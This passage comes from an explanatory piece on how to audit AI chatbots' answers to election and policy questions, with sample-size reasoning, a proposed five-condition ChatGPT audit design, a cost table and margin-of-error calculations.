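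Questions can also be related to each other. Ten questions about rent control are closer to one issue than to ten, so the auditor should calculate margins of error by issue. Tang and colleagues similarly grouped queries that came from the same article. These methods are not yet routine in election audits. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that MIT researchers who study AI answers about elections were still working out how to analyze their data rigorously.

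Published sample sizes should also be checked against the study design. Encarnación and colleagues calculated that detecting a small difference in accuracy takes at least 197 questions, but that figure is for comparing one percentage with a fixed value. Comparing two separate groups of questions would take about 393 in each group. Their study used the same questions in both conditions, and for that design 197 is enough if the correlation between paired answers is at least 0.5.

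### A modest audit

Suppose a small team wants to know whether ChatGPT passes on the framing of its sources when Americans ask about policy. It picks 100 issues and pays 400 people $1 each to write the question they would type about one of them, then draws two questions per issue. It asks each of the 200 questions under five conditions:

- in the consumer product, with search on
- in the consumer product, with search off
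- through the API, without documents
- through the API, with documents that favor one side
- through the API, with documents that favor the other side

Comparing the second and third conditions shows how far the product and the API differ when neither has documents. The team runs everything once on each of three dates, a week apart, producing 3,000 answers in total. On each date, 400 answers have to come from the product, which takes about nine hours at the limit Wang and colleagues set themselves of 150 queries every three hours.

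The prices below are assumptions, and the work of volunteers or students could lower them:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the public | 400 people at $1 | $400 |
| Pairs of opposing documents | 100 hours at $25 | $2,500 |
| Consumer accounts | 3 at $20 | $60 |
| API answers | 1,800 at 5 cents | $90 |
| Two model judges | 6,000 ratings at 2 cents | $120 |
| Human coding of 300 answers | 2 coders, 5 minutes per answer, at $25 an hour | $1,250 |
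| Programming and analysis | 60 hours at $50 | $3,000 |
| Total | | $7,420 |

Extra runs cost very little, but the money is better spent on more issues and better documents.

Suppose slant runs from −1 to +1 and the difference between the answers from opposing documents has a standard deviation of 0.6 across questions. If the two questions on an issue have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 questions are equivalent to 200 / 1.5, or about 133, independent ones. The margin of error is 1.96 × 0.6 / √133, or about ±0.10. With documents at +0.8 and −0.8, which are 1.6 apart, the team could measure transfer to within about 0.10 / 1.6, or 0.06. It should check the assumed standard deviation and correlation in a pilot with 20 issues before paying for the rest.

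This audit would be too small to detect a memory effect like the one Princeton found. If the differences between paired answers have a standard deviation of about one, reliably detecting a shift of 0.10 would take roughly 785 independent pairs. The test would also need real users with real histories, so most of the budget would go to recruiting people instead of preparing documents.
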